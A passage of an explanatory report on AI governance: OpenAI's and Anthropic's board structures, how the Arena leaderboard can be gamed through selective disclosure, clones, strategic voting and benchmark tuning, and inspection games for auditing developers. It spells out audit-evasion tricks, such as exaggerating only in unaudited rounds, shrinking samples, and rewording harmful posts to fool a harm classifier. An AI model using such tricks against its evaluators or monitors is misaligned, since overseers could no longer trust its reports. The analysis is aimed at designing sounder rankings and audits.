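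The review was more critical of the procedure. The directors had acted quickly, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond, and hadn't expected their decision to destabilise the company. The board seems to have prepared very little for the reaction, although Sutskever had spent a year preparing the case against Altman. The board's brief public explanation also gave employees almost nothing to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and their financial interest in his return.

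Altman rejoined the board after the review. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint and remove the directors of the company that runs the business. When the new structure took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The right to remove directors is a weaker check when largely the same people hold it. The restructuring also left employees free to leave together.

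### Anthropic: a trust that chooses the directors

Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company, who can select and remove a share of its directors. That share has grown over time, and Anthropic announced in 2026 that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of the board. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

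NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to work through the directors it appoints. On a board of seven, the trust's four appointees could dismiss Amodei even if the other three directors objected. If one of the four refused, the trustees could replace that director and try again. OpenAI's board had nobody above it who could replace Sutskever when he changed his mind in 2023.

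Anthropic's seven co-founders also have considerable power. Under the plan for the company's stock market listing, they decide by majority how to use a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have gone. That would make it harder for an outside group to replace the whole board at once. Existing trustees choose new ones, which keeps out shareholders who might want to capture the trust. But Anthropic says the trustees consult the company when choosing, which gives it some influence over its own supervisors.

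Anthropic's trust probably makes it easier for independent people to reach a decision that the chief executive opposes, because the trustees own no shares that would lose value. But OpenAI's directors already had the legal power to remove Altman. They lacked a way to keep the company running afterwards, and the trust doesn't provide one. If it forced out Amodei, employees could threaten to leave with him, as OpenAI's employees did with Altman. Anthropic's founders themselves left OpenAI together in 2020. Nobody has yet tested the arrangement in such a dispute.

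### What decided the outcome

The three removals gave the losing side very different alternatives:

| Case | Who had formal power | What the losing side could do | How its opponents or supporters coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens, about 417 BC | The citizens | Live abroad and keep his property | Two leaders made a deal and instructed their factions |
| Steem, 2020 | Whoever staked the most coins | Copy the blockchain and leave | The attackers used one proxy, and the defenders followed a public list |
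| OpenAI, 2023 | The board | Move to Microsoft | Employees signed one letter |

Formal authority was enough only in Athens. Hyperbolus could not set up another Athens in exile, but Steem's users could copy the software, and Altman's supporters could take their skills to a company with plenty of money and computers. In the coalition model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, expelled members lose all their power. That assumption fits an exiled politician much better than a popular chief executive whose staff can follow.

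The terms of removal matter too, because a person who would lose everything has more reason to fight. Athenian exiles kept their wealth and could expect to return, and Athens sometimes recalled them early, as it did before the Persian invasion of 480 BC. A regulator may therefore meet less resistance if it suspends a developer's licence for a fixed period and lets the company keep its other business, although a mild penalty will also deter fewer developers from breaking the rules.

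All the successful groups found an easy way to act together, but the effect of delay varied. A two-month delay gave Nicias and Alcibiades time to make a deal, while a 30-day delay would have given Steem's users time to notice the attack. Delay tends to help whichever side is not yet organised. Before a surprise attack, that side is usually the defenders, so a waiting period protects them. Delay is less helpful to a board removing a popular chief executive, whose supporters can use the time to collect signatures and job offers. Before it votes, such a board needs to arrange a successor, explain its reasons to the staff and find out what its main investor will do, although each extra person it consults may warn the chief executive.

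## Can public rankings of AI models be trusted to pick the best?

The best-known public ranking of AI models collects votes continuously from anyone who visits its website. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and now belongs to a company called Arena. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), users have submitted more than 10 million comparisons, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite the rankings when they launch a model.

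### How an arena turns votes into a ranking

A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site combines everyone's votes using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each model a strength, R, and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)).

A computer finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. Arena rescales them so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

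In mid-October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Arena's overall ranking with 1,525 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,507, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). With an 18-point lead, the top model would be expected to win 52.6 percent of direct comparisons judged by users. Against the model in 30th place, which had 1,476 points, it would be expected to win only 57 percent. Because the scores are so close, a small error in them can change many models' ranks.

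If every pair of models receives the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry ranking matches a ranking by total wins. The best-fitting strengths make each model's expected number of wins equal to its actual number, and a model with more expected wins must have a higher strength. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the full proof. Ranking by total wins is a Borda count, with one point for each rival beaten.

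Suppose each of the nine panellists from the voting example voted on every pair of models. B would have 12 wins, A 8 and C 7, the same as their Borda scores. Bradley–Terry would therefore rank A above C, although five of the nine panellists prefer C. It would also be vulnerable to copies, like the Borda count. In that example, copies let A overtake B although no panellist had changed their preferences.

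In practice, Arena compares some pairs of models far more often than others, so its ranking matches Borda's only approximately. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the calculation has given less weight since July 2025 to battles between models that appear often, which should bring the two rankings closer.

### Luck at the top

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants of a model. Each score has a standard error of 10 points, meaning that luck typically moves it about that far from the truth. Any one score has only a 2.3 percent chance of being at least two standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 is that lucky is 46 percent. On average, the best of them comes out two standard errors, or 20 points, above the truth:

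| Variants tested | Average error of the best score (standard errors) | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

In the October ranking, 19 points separated second place from sixteenth.

A leaderboard with many close rivals also tends to put a lucky model on top, even when nobody enters more than one. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a test on which 173 models had attempted 500 software tasks. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and checked how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test. After adjusting for sample size, they estimated that the joint leaders' score of 79.2 percent was 0.9 points too high.

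The top score on this test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points, so some of the announced records may have been luck. Xu and colleagues placed 13 models in the leading tier because the models' plausible ranks overlapped. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping the questions secret would not remove this luck, because it comes from which questions the test happens to contain.

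Buyers could make more use of the margins of error that Arena publishes. On its coding leaderboard in October, the margins of the top eleven models all overlapped the leader's, so the votes barely separated them. Among those with a listed price, a million tokens of output cost from $0.87 to $50.

### Publishing only the best result

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh, Nan and colleagues, accused the arena of letting a few large companies take advantage of this luck. The researchers had records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025 to find unreleased models competing under made-up names. They counted none from universities, 10 from Google and 27 from Meta, all of Meta's shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. A provider could see its private scores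 and publish only the one it liked, a practice called selective disclosure.

To test how much a developer can gain by entering several models and keeping only the best score, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models in Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped. With margins of about 20 points, the scores of two identical models will differ by 12 points on average. But a developer allowed to discard the lower score benefits from this noise even when the difference is not statistically significant.

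The size of Meta's gain is much less certain. Singh and colleagues' paper reports a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from 10 variants in another. Gains that large require the variants' scores to vary far more than they would by luck alone, so the simulated developer is mostly finding versions that voters really do prefer. Arena objected that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The same arithmetic as in the table gives about 14 points if each variant gets 3,000 votes, so Arena's estimate looks reasonable.

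Arena also argued, correctly, that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But every developer then needs the same chance to do so, and the two sides disagreed about whether they had it. Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy for preferred providers. Arena said that it had published the policy in March 2024, that private testing was open to anyone as far as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025.

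Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared less often than proprietary rivals. They disclosed all this, and some of their most important figures come from public data, but both they and Arena had an interest in the outcome.

The evidence of unequal exposure is stronger. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34 percent of all battles, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3 percent. Arena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. More exposure also gives developers more data they can train on, because they receive the questions users ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, compared with 30 percent for 83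 open-weight models together.

Training on such data seems to help. When Singh and colleagues raised its share of a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, not the live site. We therefore can't tell from this result how many places a model would gain on the leaderboard from the training.

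Arena has since changed some of its rules. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of any anonymously tested model as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. The new votes reduce the effect of luck in the earlier ones, which addresses much of the statistical problem. Under the April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site also keeps a public list of retired models and normally shows public models equally often, with exceptions for new and leading ones.

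Developers can still test several private variants and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to cap private tests at, for example, three per provider at a time, but Arena's policy includes neither measure. Arena has also become dependent on the companies it ranks. The Next Web reported that by June 2026 it was earning $100 million in annualised revenue from selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. This arrangement has some of the same problems as credit-rating agencies taking fees from the companies they rate.

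### Entering copies in public

Even if Arena published every score, a developer could gain by entering clones of its own model. Hays and colleagues studied this case, assuming that voters are honest and that the Bradley–Terry formula describes their votes correctly. Any problem they found would therefore come only from the limited number of votes.

A clone has two effects. The first, which Hays and colleagues call the lottery-ticket effect, is that the copy gets its own set of votes, which gives the developer a second chance to be lucky. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 percent chance of coming first. If one developer instead enters five copies, its chance rises to five in 14, or about 36 percent.

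The other effect, the new-competitor effect, arises because every model now also faces the clone, and those extra results slightly change all the scores, including the original's. This can help or hurt the developer, but the effect is small when there are many models and many votes. Hays and colleagues proved that, with enough models and votes, a developer gains by adding a copy of any model that has a real chance of winning a leaderboard the developer cares about, unless the developer is already sure to win.

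They then simulated Arena's leaderboards as of January 1, 2026, treating the published scores as the true ones. Adding a single clone raised some models by seven or more places. The gains were largest on specialised leaderboards such as coding, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard. The very best and worst models hardly moved on any leaderboard.

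A developer can get several chances at a high rank without trying to cheat. In the October ranking, two of Anthropic's models each appeared twice in the top ten, at different settings. Customers may well want to compare the settings, and each of these entries had at least 65,000 votes, which leaves little room for luck. Listing a model at several settings would matter more for new models with a thousand votes per entry.

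### Making developers pick a winner in advance

Arena could try to detect clones, but it often can't see a model's weights, and a developer could make small changes to disguise a copy. Hays and colleagues propose a mechanism that doesn't need to know which models are clones. They call it You-Rank-We-Rank, and it works like this:

1. Each developer ranks its own models from best to worst.
2. Users vote as usual, and the site calculates a Bradley–Terry score for every model.
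3. The site lowers any model's score that is higher than the score of a model its developer ranked above it. In other words, each model receives the lowest score among itself and all the models its developer placed ahead of it.
4. The site ranks all models by these corrected scores.

Suppose Alder enters two identical copies of a model and ranks Copy 1 first. Copy 1 scores 1,492, Copy 2 scores 1,511, and Birch's model scores 1,503. Today, Copy 2 would win. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, Copy 2's score drops to match Copy 1's 1,492, so Birch wins. If the copies' scores were swapped, Alder would win, but it would also have won with Copy 1 alone. Copy 2 can never raise Alder's best score, because Alder has to rank the copies before seeing which one scores higher by chance.

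This removes the lottery-ticket effect but leaves the new-competitor effect. Hays and colleagues say the remaining gain from clones shrinks as the square root of the number of votes per pair grows, so four times as many votes would halve the limit on that gain. The detailed proof adds a term that shrinks as the number of models grows, so the guarantee is weaker on a leaderboard with few models. In their simulations, clones gained almost nothing on average, though a few models still rose by up to two places.

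The mechanism can also make the ranking more accurate, since developers usually know something about their own models. If their rankings are correct, the mechanism cannot increase the largest error in the scores. But a developer may prefer to misreport. Suppose it has a strong closed model that cannot win the overall leaderboard and a slightly weaker open one that could win the open-weight leaderboard. If it ranks them honestly, an unlucky score for the closed model would lower the open model's score, so it ranks the open model first. Correcting scores separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, but two models may then appear in a different order on different leaderboards.

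The more serious weakness is that real models arrive one after another. A developer could enter a clone, wait for its score, and then enter another clone ranked above the first. The first clone's low score does not limit the second's, so the developer can repeat this until a clone scores well by luck. The site could require developers to rank new entries below their old ones, but then a better new model could never overtake its predecessor. Hays and colleagues leave the problem open. Discarding a model's early votes once it is in place would probably help more than any rule about self-ranking.

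### Manipulating the votes, the entrants or the questions

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, studied manipulation by outsiders as well as by developers. They added manipulated data to a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and recalculated the ranking.

In strategic voting, someone who wants to promote model A votes for it whenever it appears. When it doesn't appear, they can often help it by voting for the worse of the two answers, because that takes points from A's stronger rivals. By adding up to 10,000 such votes, Fleisig and colleagues raised some models by as many as 15 places, and 21 of the 55 models rose more than ten places. A slower method, which recalculates the scores for every vote to find the more helpful choice, raised some by as many as 20. A gain of two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 votes. The voter has to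 recognise models whose names are hidden, and the researchers found this possible often enough for the method to work.

Very few votes can decide a ranking when two models are nearly level. Researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. Both models were versions of GPT-4, so a user who trusted the wrong ranking would have lost very little.

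Strategic nomination means entering copies of a third model to change how two others rank. Suppose each pair of models gets 100 votes. B beats A by 55 to 45, A beats C by 70 to 30, and B beats C by 65 to 35. B leads with 120 wins to A's 115. If someone enters two copies of C, A gets another 140 wins and B another 130, so A leads by 255 to 250, even though B still beats A in their direct comparison. Fleisig and colleagues raised one model from 19th place to fourth by adding ten copies of the model that helped it most, though gains of one to seven places were more typical.

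Strategic prompting changes the questions instead. If a model is unusually good in one language, its supporters can ask questions in that language and vote honestly. This raised models by up to 15 places, and as few as 500 extra questions were sometimes enough to change a rank. Strategic prompting is probably the hardest of the three to forbid, because nobody has lied and a Hungarian who asks ordinary questions in Hungarian affects the ranking in the same way as a manipulator.

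Combining nomination and prompting raised one model by 45 places, even though every vote was honest. That was an extreme case, since only nine models gained more than ten places this way.

All these experiments used old data, not the live site. The manipulator could add about a tenth as many votes as the dataset already held. The effort needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of existing votes, so the same share of Arena's text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, would be about 500,000. However, some specialised leaderboards are about as small as the dataset, which makes them more realistic targets. Arena also removes votes that follow questions about a model's identity, and since September 2025 it has removed users with statistically unusual voting patterns. The simulations did not include these filters or any review by Arena of the copies of C.

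Fleisig and colleagues suggest a different defence for each method. Verified accounts would make it harder for one person to cast thousands of votes, and the site could look for voters whose choices always help the same model. The site could counter strategic prompting by grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight. That protects the ranking from a large number of questions in one language, but someone then has to decide how much Hungarian should count compared with English or programming.

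The paper proposes countering nomination by giving less weight to wins by weak models. The top model's wins get a weight of one, the second's a half, the third's a third, and so on. This follows a variant of the Borda count used in Nauru. Studies of Pacific elections cited in the paper found strategic voting and nomination effective in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count, and much less so in Nauru. On the Arena data, the change limited the worst cases but did not remove the incentive to manipulate. The largest gain from nomination fell from 15 places to eight, while the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places.

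### Training for the test

A developer can also train its model to do well on a particular ranking. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to please human voters on LMArena. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The ordinary version did much worse when it went on the leaderboard (The Decoder, *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*).

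Suppose that Alder's model would score 80 on a benchmark and Birch's 78, and that these scores reflect their real quality. For $1 million, either company can tune its model to the benchmark, which adds 5 points but does nothing for customers. First place is worth $3 million in extra sales. The profits are:

| | Birch doesn't tune | Birch tunes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder doesn't tune** | Alder $3 million, Birch $0 | Alder $0, Birch $2 million |
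| **Alder tunes** | Alder $2 million, Birch $0 | Alder $2 million, Birch loses $1 million |

If Alder doesn't tune, Birch will. If Birch tunes, Alder must tune to stay ahead. Birch's money is then wasted, so it stops. That lets Alder save money by stopping too, and the cycle starts again. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, with Alder tuning two times in three and Birch one time in three. The worse model then comes first one time in nine, and the two companies together spend an average of $1 million to no one's benefit. Customers can't tell from the ranking which companies tuned or whether the better model came first.

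*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses a game of this kind and examines a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same training for the benchmark before testing it. Fleisig and colleagues describe it as a way to change developers' incentives. In the example, both models would gain 5 points from the evaluator's training. If any further tuning by Birch could add only 1 point, Birch would reach 84 against Alder's 85, and neither company would have a reason to pay for it.

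The remedy depends on that last assumption. If Birch could still gain 3 points by tuning, more than the real gap between the models, the incentive would return. The evaluator also needs permission to train each model, which developers of closed models may refuse. The test would measure how good a model is after extra training, but most customers use the model as it comes. That may be the better measure for a hospital that plans to train a model on its own records.

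An open arena is harder to fix in this way because it has no defined task to train for beyond pleasing voters. Some of what pleases them has little to do with quality. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of certain lengths tend to do better. A shared ranking may also influence what developers build. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers that divide their spending among capabilities, and studies how a common leaderboard coordinates those decisions and affects the diversity of models. If voters reward the same few qualities in every model, the second-best developer may do better by imitating the leader than by serving people who want something else.

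### From a low rank to removal

A model with a low rank usually stays on sale, so a leaderboard can remove it only if someone acts on the ranking. Companies seem to expect buyers to do so. They advertise their ranks and pay Arena for evaluations, and Meta tested 27 variants. Hays and colleagues also cite press coverage as evidence that consumers and investors take the rankings seriously. This evidence shows that people pay attention to rankings, but not that a developer loses customers when its model falls five places.

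*Demand for LLMs* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that customers react quickly. The study tracked daily use of models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software access to many companies' models, for three months in early 2025. Demand for existing models persisted even though switching seemed easy, perhaps because of their brand or because they worked well with a particular coding tool. Some new releases took users from existing models, while others expanded the market. The data do not cover people who use ChatGPT or similar apps directly, and the study examined launches rather than changes in rank. A better test would compare the later sales of models that narrowly reached first place with those of models that narrowly missed it, since luck often decides between them.

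The influence of rankings on researchers is also unclear. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use leaderboards, starts from the possibilities that rankings narrow the questions researchers ask and the models they choose, and that many researchers distrust the rankings or use them selectively.

Rankings may have their greatest effect before a model is released. Singh and colleagues note that developers often have several versions with different strengths, and a clear lead in an arena can decide which one they release. The public never gets to use the others, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it made the right choice.

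A low rank can lead to a model's removal from the leaderboard. Arena's policy allows it to retire a model from battles if, for example, several providers offer cheaper models with strictly better overall scores. In 2025, Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, but Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the models that had disappeared without notice, 64 percent were open-weight or open-source.

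Retired models can remain on sale, but they no longer get votes, so new votes can't correct the rank of a model that placed too low because of bad luck or manipulation. Retiring models can also make the remaining scores less reliable. Bradley–Terry can compare two models that were never matched directly, but only through a chain of shared opponents, and each retirement can break some of these chains.

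A high rank doesn't protect a model from removal by other means. Arena added Claude Fable 5 to several of its leaderboards on June 10, 2026, shortly before the US government forced the model off the market. Arena added it to the search leaderboard on June 15, while it was unavailable. After the model returned, Arena recalculated the model's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 on, and in October the model was still among the top four overall.

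## When does an audit catch or deter a developer who expects it?

Developers choose what to enter on a leaderboard, but an auditor can ask for things they would rather not show, such as incident records or the results of abandoned tests. Every check costs money, so most of the time auditors aren't checking. This creates what game theorists call an inspection game, in which a developer tempted to skip a safety test considers how likely a check is, and the auditor considers how likely it is that the developer skipped the test.

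### The inspection game

Suppose Alder must run safety tests before each release. Skipping them saves it g = $2 million, but getting caught costs it P = $8 million in fines and lost business. A check costs the auditor c = $200,000, and catching a violation is worth b = $2 million to the auditor, perhaps in reputation and future funding. Assume for now that a check always reveals any violation.

| | Auditor checks | Auditor doesn't check |
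|---|---|---|
| **Alder skips the tests** | Alder loses $6 million, auditor gains $1.8 million | Alder gains $2 million, auditor $0 |
| **Alder runs the tests** | Alder $0, auditor loses $0.2 million | Both $0 |

If the auditor always checked, Alder would run the tests. The auditor would then save its money, so Alder would skip them, and the auditor would start checking again. The only equilibrium is for both to be unpredictable:

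1. If the auditor checks with probability q, skipping the tests earns Alder g − qP on average. This is zero when q = g/P, or 25 percent. At any higher rate Alder would always run the tests, and at any lower rate it would always skip them.
2. If Alder skips the tests with probability v, a check earns the auditor vb − c on average. This is zero when v = c/b, or 10 percent.

Each side is willing to randomise only if its two options are equally good, so the auditor checks 25 percent of the time and Alder skips the tests 10 percent of the time. With many developers, the 10 percent can also be the share that skip the tests.

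Real audits miss some faults. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80 percent of the time. The chance of finding a given fault is then 32 percent in one audit and 68.6 percent over three annual audits. The second figure assumes the audits are independent, but all three will miss a fault that the auditor's method cannot detect. If checks on Alder worked only 32 percent of the time, the auditor would have to check 78 percent of releases, and Alder would skip the tests 31 percent of the time. If checks worked less than 25 percent of the time, even checking every release would not deter Alder.

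Violations also vary in degree. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an operator that must remove people's data from a trained model and chooses how thoroughly to do it, while an auditor chooses how intensively to inspect. Such an operator can fall slightly short of full removal and still be hard to catch.

### The paradox of penalties

Alder's violation rate, c/b, does not depend on the penalty P. If the penalty doubles to $16 million, the auditor halves its checks to 12.5 percent, and Alder still skips the tests 10 percent of the time. Undetected violations rise from 7.5 to 8.75 percent of releases. A larger penalty deters developers at first, but the auditor then finds few violations and checks less often, until skipping the tests is worth the risk again. Reducing violations requires making checks cheaper or making catching a violation more valuable to the auditor. Halving the cost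 of a check would halve the violation rate.

The political scientist Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, analysed crime in this way, as a game between criminals and the police. He warned against treating the chance of getting caught as fixed, like the chance of rain, when it depends on what the police expect.

The paradox depends on strong assumptions, including that a larger penalty does not make catching a violation more valuable to the auditor. If the auditor kept a quarter of every fine, doubling the fine would double b, the auditor's benefit from catching a violation, and halve the violation rate.

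Another assumption is that both sides settle into equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, replaced players who calculate their best strategy with finite populations of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. Crime and inspection then rise and fall in cycles until, by chance, one type of behaviour dies out. Crime was more likely to be the behaviour that died out when penalties were either high or barely above the gain from crime, and least likely when they were in between. When inspectors were very scarce, the size of the penalty stopped mattering. I would not set a fine by these results, because nobody in the model returns to a behaviour that has died out, whereas a developer can start skipping tests again at any time.

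Both players can also be AI models. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write code or decline, and another to write a test that would expose a bug. Their equilibrium has the same form as Alder's, with an added penalty for challenging correct work. If checking an honest developer cost Alder's auditor another $200,000 in complaints, the violation rate would rise from 10 to 18 percent.

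Agarwal and colleagues let a controller switch between eight sets of rewards during training, so that the auditor would keep checking even as the first model improved. Wrong answers fell from 62 to 29 percent of all responses on held-out problems, but stayed around 60 percent with fixed rewards. The first model also declined to answer more often, and on a separate set of problems it solved fewer overall than a model trained with a simple fixed reward. The researchers trained each version only once. Because they compared changing rewards with fixed ones, the experiment doesn't show what a larger penalty would do by itself.

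### Announcing the audit rate in advance

Suppose the auditor instead announces that it will check a random 26 percent of releases, and sticks to it. Skipping the tests would now cost Alder $80,000 on average, so Alder always runs them. The checks cost $52,000 per release, compared with $50,000 before, and violations fall from 10 percent to zero. Larger penalties also become useful again. With a penalty of $16 million, the auditor could get the same result by checking 13 percent of releases.

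In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) argue in *Inspection games*, a survey of the field, that committing first suits inspectors naturally.

The promise is hard to keep because an auditor that never finds anything will be tempted to stop auditing and save the $52,000. Once Alder notices, it will start skipping tests again. An auditor that cares only about catching violations has an even worse incentive. It would rather announce an audit rate of 24 percent, at which Alder always skips the tests, and earn $432,000 per release from the violations it catches. Someone who wants to prevent violations therefore has to set the rate. The budget also has to last. Von Stengel describes a game with a limited number of inspections, in which an inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to a strategy, but only as long as inspections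 remain.

Sometimes the developer moves first, and the enforcer has to respond to a violation that has already happened. *Commitment versus Flexibility* considers this case when the violation is visible and irreversible. For example, a developer might publish a model's weights without the required tests, and the copies could not be recalled after a later audit.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) extends commitment by an authority to cases with many participants who make different claims. Its motivating cases are welfare and loan applications, but developers who describe their own safety measures are in a similar position. In the model, the authority announces how often it will audit each type of claim, and the applicants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the authority.

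In the simplest example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. The penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4, and an audit costs 1. If the authority audits a share p of the claims for 2, a false claim earns 2 − 4p on average, while an honest claim for 1 earns 1. Everyone therefore claims 2 when p is below one quarter and claims honestly when it is above. As p rises past one quarter, the authority's payoff jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.9. If the audit rate is just above one quarter, a small budget cut could therefore lead everyone entitled to 1 to claim 2.

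If all 100 applicants are honest, only 50 claim 2, and 13 audits are enough to keep them honest. But if all 100 claim 2, 13 audits cover only 13 percent of the claims, and applicants gain by lying. Das and colleagues proved that with a fixed budget of 25 audits or fewer, everyone lying is an equilibrium whatever the authority does. To rule out that equilibrium, the authority needs a budget of more than 25 audits, even though it may need to carry out only 13.

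They also proved that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never makes the authority worse off if it chooses its audit rates well. But they assume that an audit always exposes a lie, which is optimistic for tests of AI models.

### When the developer has little left to lose

If the penalty is removal, P is what the developer would lose by going out of business. In a good year, Alder's licence may be worth $8 million, and checking a little over 25 percent of releases deters it. If the licence is worth only $2.5 million, the auditor has to check more than 80 percent. Once it is worth less than the $2 million Alder saves by skipping the tests, even checking every release won't deter it. A developer near bankruptcy also most needs the $2 million. An auditor that checks every developer equally often will therefore waste effort on healthy companies and fail to deter those near bankruptcy.

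One answer is to collect a deposit while the developer still has money. The rules for confiscating it matter a good deal. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows this for blockchain services in which independent operators run AI models for customers. An operator can save money by secretly running a cheaper model, so the service rechecks a random sample of the work and takes part of the deposit of any operator it catches.

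Suppose an operator deposits $1,000, the service checks 1 percent of the time, and each catch costs the operator 20 percent of the remaining deposit. The expected penalty for cheating is $2. If using a cheaper model also saves $2, the operator at first expects to gain nothing by cheating. After one catch, the deposit falls to $800 and the expected penalty to $1.60, while the saving is still $2. Each further catch makes cheating more attractive. Shang and colleagues estimated that operators on three existing services could earn 1.5 to 8 percent more by cheating persistently than by staying honest.

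Expelling operators whose deposit falls below a minimum hardly helps, because by then they have already made most of their profit from cheating. Taking the whole deposit at the first offence works, but a single false alarm ruins an honest operator. Shang and colleagues propose checking suspicious operators more often, taking a larger share of the deposit from those with bad records, and holding deposits for a while after an operator asks to leave. In simulations with deliberately weak initial penalties, these measures cut the profits of the strongest cheating strategies by 31 to 54 percent.

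### How developers adapt to the auditor's routine

So far, a developer has either broken the rules or followed them. A company that reports to a regulator for years can also adjust what it reports, and when. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure every six months for six years. In some rounds an auditor compares the report with the truth, and objects if the difference exceeds the margin of error for the company's sample. With an audit every third round, five tricks had these results:

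| What the company does | Average number of rounds before the auditor objects |
|---|---|
| Always adds 5 percentage points | 2.0 |
| Calculates the figure five ways and reports the highest | 2.7 |
| Reports the figure from two rounds earlier | 6.4 |
| Cuts its sample from 1,000 to 100 and adds 5 points | Never |
| Adds 5 points only in rounds without an audit | Never |

The smaller sample hides a 5-point exaggeration because it widens the margin of error from about 3 points to almost 10. More frequent audits didn't help. Under one policy, a suspicious gap led to at least twice as many audits, up to eight in the 12 rounds, but they still gave no grounds for an objection. Requiring a sample of at least 500 exposed the trick at the first audit, although that rule would also penalise a company that has few users.

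The last trick depends on the company knowing the audit dates. Choosing four audit rounds at random made no difference when the company could see the schedule. For a secret schedule, Burnat and Davidson tested two other strategies, exaggerating in every round and guessing which rounds were safe. The auditor caught both in all 30 simulations.

That result offers limited reassurance, because both strategies involve exaggerating in at least eight of the 12 rounds. A company that exaggerated in only one round would have a two-in-three chance of escaping four secret audits. The benchmark also leaves out profits and penalties, so it can't show which trick a real company would choose. It does support two simple precautions for regulators, keeping audit dates secret and setting a minimum sample size.

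### Improving the score without reducing the harm

A company can also report its score accurately and still mislead the auditor. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) considers a platform that recommends posts to children. A regulator uses a classifier to score each post from 0 to 1 for apparent harm, and sets a limit on the average score. The platform can often get a lower score for the same harmful post by changing its caption or wording.

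In one of the paper's examples, a harmful post scores 0.95 in its original form and 0.15 after rewording. With a limit of 0.20, the platform can recommend only reworded harmful posts and still pass the audit.

The proposed repair is to group versions of a post that mean the same thing and give each the highest score in its group. The reworded post then also scores 0.95. If every group of harmful posts scores at least 0.85, an average score of 0.20 guarantees that at most 0.20/0.85, or 23.5 percent, of recommendations are harmful. This holds whatever the platform is trying to maximise.

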